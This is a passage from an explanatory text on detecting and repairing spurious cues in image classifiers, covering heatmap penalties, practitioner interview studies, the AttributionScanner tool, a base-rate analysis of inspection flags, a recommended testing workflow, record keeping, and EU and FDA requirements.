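loss = ℓ + λ Σ (1 − cᵢ) · (∂ℓ/∂xᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 for pixels on the object and 0 elsewhere, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A related method, RR-ClArC, penalises sensitivity to a direction that represents the cue in one of the network's layers. In Delzer and Bender's comparison it sometimes did very well, but small changes in its settings could ruin the result. On the follicles with SpRAy's labels, it performed slightly worse than the uncorrected network.

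Recent work applies similar ideas to vision transformers. Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues presented a method at ICCV in 2025 that Wang and Lu class among those that suppress spurious activations or regions inside the network. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (CVPR 2026), Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein trained transformers so that their relevance maps matched outlines of meaningful parts, such as a bird's long beak and wings, and avoided the background. This worked better than using an outline of the whole bird.

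After training of this kind, the heatmaps will look clean because the penalty rewards clean heatmaps, but the network may be able to produce them while still using the cue. Suppose an arm adds 4 × min(1, 2m) to the dumbbell logit, where m is the share of the arm that is visible. When the whole arm is visible, m is 1 and the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero. The arm therefore adds nothing to the penalty and stays dark in a gradient heatmap, even though removing it would lower the logit by 4.

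Heatmaps can also miss a cue when the network is trained without a penalty. In the tennis example, one heatmap suggested that the network wasn't relying on the person. But when the researchers removed the person, the network missed the racket, and when they removed the racket and left the person, it still reported a racket. Wang and Lu's experiments suggest another way a cue could go undetected. Its influence spreads beyond its original position as it passes through the layers, so a heatmap from a late layer could show nothing unusual over the arm.

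*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) penalises inconsistent attributions, then presents attribution maps as part of the evidence that the network has stopped using gender to predict hair colour. It also reports better performance on the worst cases, which is more convincing. Elisha and colleagues tested their networks on five sets of images from other sources. Accuracy on those images wasn't part of the training objective, so an improvement there is much better evidence of a successful repair than a cleaner attribution map is.

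## Deciding whether to release the classifier

A team can always run another round of tests and repairs, so at some point someone has to decide that the classifier is good enough. In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) studied how people make this decision. They interviewed 18 practitioners, all with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, about an imaginary case. In it, an intern had trained a network to recognise kitchens, bedrooms and other rooms for a system that helps blind people, and the company wanted to know whether the network was ready.

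The researchers hid training mishaps in the case. The training photographs came from the web and showed elegant rooms in high resolution, while blind users would photograph ordinary rooms with simple cameras. Some objects were also associated with one type of room, such as televisions with living rooms.

### What practitioners check and what they skip

Most participants concentrated on the classifier's wrong answers. They typically began with the confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others. Only two worried about the difference between the web photographs and the ones users would take. Of the participants with moderate or high experience in computer vision, 75% did not mention looking for hidden faults until the interviewer prompted them.

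A few people said odd features don't matter as long as the answers are right, and one of them stops looking at heatmaps once accuracy reaches 99.9%. Ignoring odd features is reasonable only if the test images resemble the ones the classifier will see after release, and in this case they didn't.

Participants mentioned almost no explanation methods other than heatmaps, which they used to look for problems in the data, judge whether the network had learned anything meaningful, and explain the model to clients. Some looked at a few heatmaps as a last check after choosing the model.

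Most participants also didn't test their ideas about what had gone wrong. Three did, for example by masking everything except the suspected feature. The others changed the data or the network, retrained the network and checked whether its score improved. *VibE* (Yuan, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports the same habit among seven computer vision engineers at a technology company. One had worked on a food detector that did badly on some burgers. All of those photographs also showed other dishes, and it remained unclear whether the fries, the bread, both or neither caused the errors. Editing the fries out of a few dozen photographs would have been an easy way to find out. Collecting new data is usually expensive, and the engineers had no guarantee that it would help.

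*A Unified Interactive Model Evaluation for Classification, Object Detection, and Instance Segmentation* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 151 computer vision experts. The experts usually got an overview from accuracy figures or a confusion matrix, then looked for weak subsets by writing rules by hand and checking the results one at a time. 62% said they concentrated on evaluating models and 13% on labelling data, so many people who judge a classifier may seldom look through its training photographs.

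The participants in Balayn and colleagues' interviews didn't agree on when to stop. One wanted accuracy above 95% because the users were blind. Others would have compared the network with earlier models, or with how often people disagree about the same photographs, and some left the decision to the client. Nobody had a precise way to judge how serious each fault was. These were one-hour conversations about an imaginary network, and the same people may be more thorough at work. Still, they were asked directly whether the network was ready, so it's telling that so few brought up hidden faults themselves.

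#### Who does the inspecting

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organisations. Where organisations used explanations, the users were mostly the engineers who had built the model, checking it before release. Most organisations treated the judgement of domain experts, such as loan officers, as the standard for a good explanation. None of the interviewees had deployed a method that explains a model as a whole, although some had studied such methods.

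One organisation analysed drivers' facial expressions on video. Its engineers trained two networks on the same videos, one to detect smiles and the other to detect raised cheeks. Both networks relied on the mouth, which was fine for smiles but a training mishap for raised cheeks, which tend to accompany smiles. The engineers found heatmaps useful on very small datasets, but they couldn't review them for 100 million frames, and they learned very little from averaging them across videos. They considered sorting the heatmaps into groups, but a person would still have had to label each group.

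### AttributionScanner

Xuan, Piazentin Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, built a tool that works much like this. It takes a trained classifier and a set of photographs, and needs no labels for possible cues:

1. Make a Grad-CAM heatmap for each photograph and scale it so that its values W add up to one.
2. Average the network's features F over all positions in the photograph, using the heatmap as weights: F_W = Σ Wᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ. The result mainly describes the regions that drove the prediction.
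3. Group photographs with similar averages, increasing the number of groups until the members of each are alike.
4. Generate one picture per group by adjusting an image until its features match the group's average.
5. Ask a person to mark some groups as relying on core features or spurious cues, and estimate the rest from their similarity to the marked groups.
6. Add noise to the highlighted regions in the spurious groups and retrain the network.

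Unlike slice discovery, the tool also groups photographs that the classifier gets right, so it can reveal a cue that leads to correct answers. The researchers tried it on a classifier that detected grey hair in celebrity photographs with 98.0% accuracy. Some groups had heatmaps centred on the mouth, the eyes or the background, and the tool also revealed wrong labels.

To measure the repair, Xuan and colleagues compared accuracy with noise over the spurious regions (C) and with noise over the core regions (S):

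relative core sensitivity = (C − S) / (2 × min(a, 1 − a)), where a = (C + S)/2

The score is 0 when there is no gap and 1 when the gap is as large as the average accuracy allows. On Waterbirds, the score rose from 0.005 to 0.274 after the repair, and ordinary accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%. For grey hair, the score rose from 0.068 to 0.369, with almost no change in accuracy. The measure favours the repair because the network had just trained on photographs with noise over the spurious regions. Worst-group accuracy would have been a fairer test, but the researchers didn't report it.

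Ten machine learning experts also tried the tool. Eight strongly agreed that it helps people validate models, and all ten were confident in what they had found. But nobody did the same task without the tool for comparison, and the researchers didn't count missed faults or false alarms. The experts also knew beforehand that the bird classifier was probably biased. The study therefore shows that these experts liked the tool, but not how many faults a team would find with it.

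A person can also lead the search. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao et al., 2023) presents a method in which users explore groups of images by describing them in words, and a language model suggests more groups. The groups users found had failure rates two to three times as high as those of groups found by automatic clustering. Retraining on examples from these groups fixed the faults on new images too, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

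### What a flag is worth

Suppose a team inspects a classifier with 1,000 classes and flags the suspicious ones. Assume that 20% of the classes have a training mishap, and that inspection flags half of these and 20% of the sound classes. The chance that a flagged class has a mishap is then

(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 0.38

The team then runs a confirming test on each flagged class, such as adding the suspected cue to other photographs. Assume that this test confirms 90% of the real mishaps and wrongly confirms 5% of the sound classes:

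| Classes | With a mishap | Sound | Chance of a mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Flagged | 100 | 160 | 38% |
| Not flagged | 100 | 640 | 14% |
| Flagged and confirmed | 90 | 8 | 92% |
| Flagged but not confirmed | 10 | 152 | 6% |

The confirming test ensures that nearly all the repairs go to real mishaps, when most would otherwise go to classes that don't need them. But it can't check the 740 unflagged classes, because nobody has suggested a cue to test there. Even if every repair works, 110 mishaps remain, including 100 that inspection never flagged.

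If a second inspector had the same hit rate and made independent mistakes, the chance of a mishap in a class that neither inspector flags would fall to 9%. In practice, two people looking at the same heatmaps will tend to miss the same mishaps, so the gain would be smaller.

All these rates are assumptions. The hit rate of one half is close to the best result in the 2023 experiment with implanted faults, where people chose from a list of answers. The false alarm rate is a guess. The results also depend heavily on how common mishaps are. If only 5% of classes have one, the chance of a mishap in a flagged class drops from 38% to 12%.

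### An order of work

The evidence suggests the following order, although nobody has tested it as a whole. The numbers in the stop rules are judgement calls, and a team should adapt them to its own case.

1. List plausible cues with a domain expert before anyone looks at a heatmap. Go through random photographs of each important class and ask what else tends to appear in them and how they were collected. Then write down the lowest acceptable accuracy for any group and the highest acceptable spurious score for any cue. Stop when another 50 photographs add nothing to the list.

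2. Test the classifier by group and by site, using the settings it will have after release. Stop and repair if a group is clearly below the limit. If the result is uncertain, collect more images. With a limit of 90%, a group that scores 93% on 385 images passes, because the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90.5% to 95.5%. The same score on 100 images leaves the question open, since the interval starts at 88%.

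3. Inspect the classes where errors would cost most. Look at heatmaps, images generated for the class score, and real photographs, including some with middling scores. Stop when two people have separately gone through the same material and written down their suspicions. A class without a flag has not passed a test, so the results from the previous steps still matter there.

4. Confirm each suspicion by changing the image, with a control edit for comparison. Drop the suspicion only when the test is large enough to rule out an unacceptable effect. If none of 500 edited photographs changes label, the true rate is probably below 0.6%. With 100 photographs, it could be as high as 3%.

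5. Repair the confirmed faults. If two attempts fail, remove the class, restrict where people may use the classifier, send the affected images to a person, or don't release it.

6. Repeat all the tests on fresh images, and inspect the repaired network for new cues. Release it only if it meets every limit from the first step. If the team changes the network because of these results, the images are no longer fresh, so it should set aside several batches at the start.

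Testing with the release settings matters because a classifier can rank images well at a new site even when its threshold no longer works there. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH chest X-rays and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. At Stanford, one network detected oedema (here, fluid in the lungs) in only 0.8% of the patients who had it, compared with 42.4% at NIH. Its AUC for the condition was still above 0.82, so a team that looked only at AUC would have missed the problem.

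The confirming step matters even when a heatmap looks right. *Mask of truth* (2024) covered parts of medical images to see what classifiers depended on. For chest X-rays, the accuracy figures gave strong evidence that the classifiers relied on irrelevant regions. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the figures showed no sign of a problem, but the paper warns that the network may have used the wrong feature within the correct region.

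### Heatmaps as a safeguard after release

A team with doubts might release the classifier anyway and show a heatmap next to each prediction, hoping that users will notice when the network looks in the wrong place. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps contain such a warning. For each condition that a network reported, they calculated

E = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

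If sensible heatmaps go with correct predictions, E should be higher for true positives than for false positives. For one of the networks, E separated the two with an AUC of 0.48 at NIH, 0.49 at Stanford and 0.62 in Hanoi, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The amount by which the network's score exceeded its threshold separated them better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.65, 0.61 and 0.69 respectively.

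Adding E to a detector based on the network's confidence never raised the AUC by more than 0.011. In Hanoi, 57% of this network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half that scored highest relative to the threshold lowered that share to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest E lowered it only to 50%.

E measures only whether the heatmap falls on the chest, so a radiologist who studied the details might do better. The experiment also covered errors in single images rather than searching for a cue that recurs across many. Still, the experiment gives a team no reason to rely on heatmaps to catch mistakes that the team failed to fix before release.

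### What to record

Many of the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study kept few records beyond the versions of a model, yet they wanted to know how the intern had processed the data and what he had already tried. The researchers recommend recording the intermediate models and the reasons for each experiment as well. For another person to check a release decision, the record should contain:

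- the exact versions of the network, its training data and its thresholds
- the list of cues and the limits, with the date and the names of the people who set them
- the result and number of images for every group and site, including the failures
- the pictures that each inspector saw, the settings and starting noise behind any generated ones, and what the inspector wrote before comparing notes
- every suspicion, including those the team dropped, with the edited images and controls
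- every attempted repair and its effect on the other cues
- the source of the fresh images and how often the team has used them
- the remaining faults, the classes nobody inspected, and the name of the person who accepted the risk

A team can easily leave the suspicions it dropped out of the record, but without them a reviewer can't tell whether the team tested an idea and found nothing or never thought of it. A good way to check the record is to ask a colleague to repeat one of its confirming tests without help.

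### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets duties for providers of "high-risk" systems, which would almost certainly not include an online shop's dumbbell classifier. Providers must test a high-risk system before release against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. They must also examine their data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and take account of the setting in which people will use the system. The technical documentation must include test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

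The Act also requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, but it doesn't prescribe heatmaps or any other method. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

In October 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration, Health Canada and the UK's medicines regulator published ten non-binding principles for medical devices that use machine learning. They call for test data that are independent of the training data, patients who represent the intended population, and tests under clinically relevant conditions. Under the principles, users should also receive clear information about known limitations and performance in relevant subgroups. A hospital's heatmaps could support a submission to a regulator,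 but they wouldn't supply the subgroup results.
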